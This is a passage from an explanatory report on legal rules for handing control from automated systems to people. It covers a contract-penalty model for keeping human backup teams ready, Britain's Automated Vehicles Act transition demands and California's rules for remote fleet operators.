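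Courts do not always enforce such promises. American contract law generally limits agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts will enforce a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping human skills available could be such an interest. This makes the argument circular, because firms maintain those skills only if courts enforce large sums, which courts do only if there are skills to protect.

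He expresses this with a formula for *m*, the multiple of the actual loss that people expect courts to enforce:

next *m* = 1 + λ × F(*m*)

F(*m*) is the share of cases in which a penalty of *m* times the loss would be large enough to prove that the fallback is real, and λ is the most that courts will add to compensation, as a multiple of the loss. For England he sets λ at 3. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, the penalty is large enough in about 46% of cases, so the next value of *m* is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. Expectations then keep rising until they reach 4. If they start below 1.77, they fall to 1, where courts award only compensation and no firm can prove that its fallback is real.

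In the model, a temporary shock can also do permanent damage. In January 2026 some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their policies, which reduces the amount that firms can credibly promise. In Bauer's calculation, if that amount falls to 1.5 times the value of the work for three periods, expectations drop below 1.77 and do not recover when the insurance returns.

These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that firms write the largest penalty the law could allow, and courts enforce either all of it or only compensation. The second is that courts protect the interest in human skills only where a penalty of the expected size would distinguish honest firms from the rest. The third is that cases differ in how easy failures are to prove, but proof is never certain. The second assumption is the most doubtful, since a judge could easily think that a backup team is worth protecting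 without asking whether penalties elsewhere in the market are large enough. Bauer chose the numbers to fit legal sources and did not estimate them from data, and he knows of no court that has accepted the interest. He had a computer check some of the proofs, which makes the logic reliable but does not test the assumptions. He discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy.

If he is right, a contract could give the agent's developer a good reason to keep engineers ready to take over the network. But the developer would pay any penalty to the electricity company that signed the contract, not to the hospital's patients. The contract also wouldn't help if the electricity company itself had removed an option.

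### Handing over control of a driverless car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than any of these rules because it sets conditions for when a machine may hand control to a person. It creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who sits in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car but is not driving. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the company responsible for the technology answers to the regulator. The immunity does not cover matters the user-in-charge can control, such as insurance.

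When the car needs help, it issues a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set period. The government may authorise such a car only if the person will notice the demand and the period is long enough to prepare for driving and take control. The car must continue to drive safely in the meantime and be able to deal safely with a person who never responds. Once the period ends, the person loses the immunity and becomes responsible as a driver.

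The Act does not specify the period in seconds. A separate United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. Ten seconds may be enough when the car can act safely if the driver does not respond, but the operator's 40 seconds are not enough, because the homes lose power if she does nothing. By the standard of the British Act, the agent should not be allowed to hand her that decision.

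The Act has limits as a model, partly because a power network cannot pull over as a car usually can. The immunity applies to criminal charges, while compensation comes from the car's insurer, which must pay the victim first and can then pursue the manufacturer. A safety driver in a test car, such as the Uber employee in Tempe, would not qualify, because the immunity covers only authorised vehicles. The scheme is not yet complete, and in June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

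California has a narrower rule for companies that supervise fleets remotely. Since July 2026, they have had to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. When officials send an electronic message marking off an area, the company must within two minutes direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Waymo's hotline had left dispatchers on hold during the San Francisco power cut. Employing someone to answer the phone is not enough to meet the new deadline, and a car stuck in traffic cannot leave the area even if the company responds in time.
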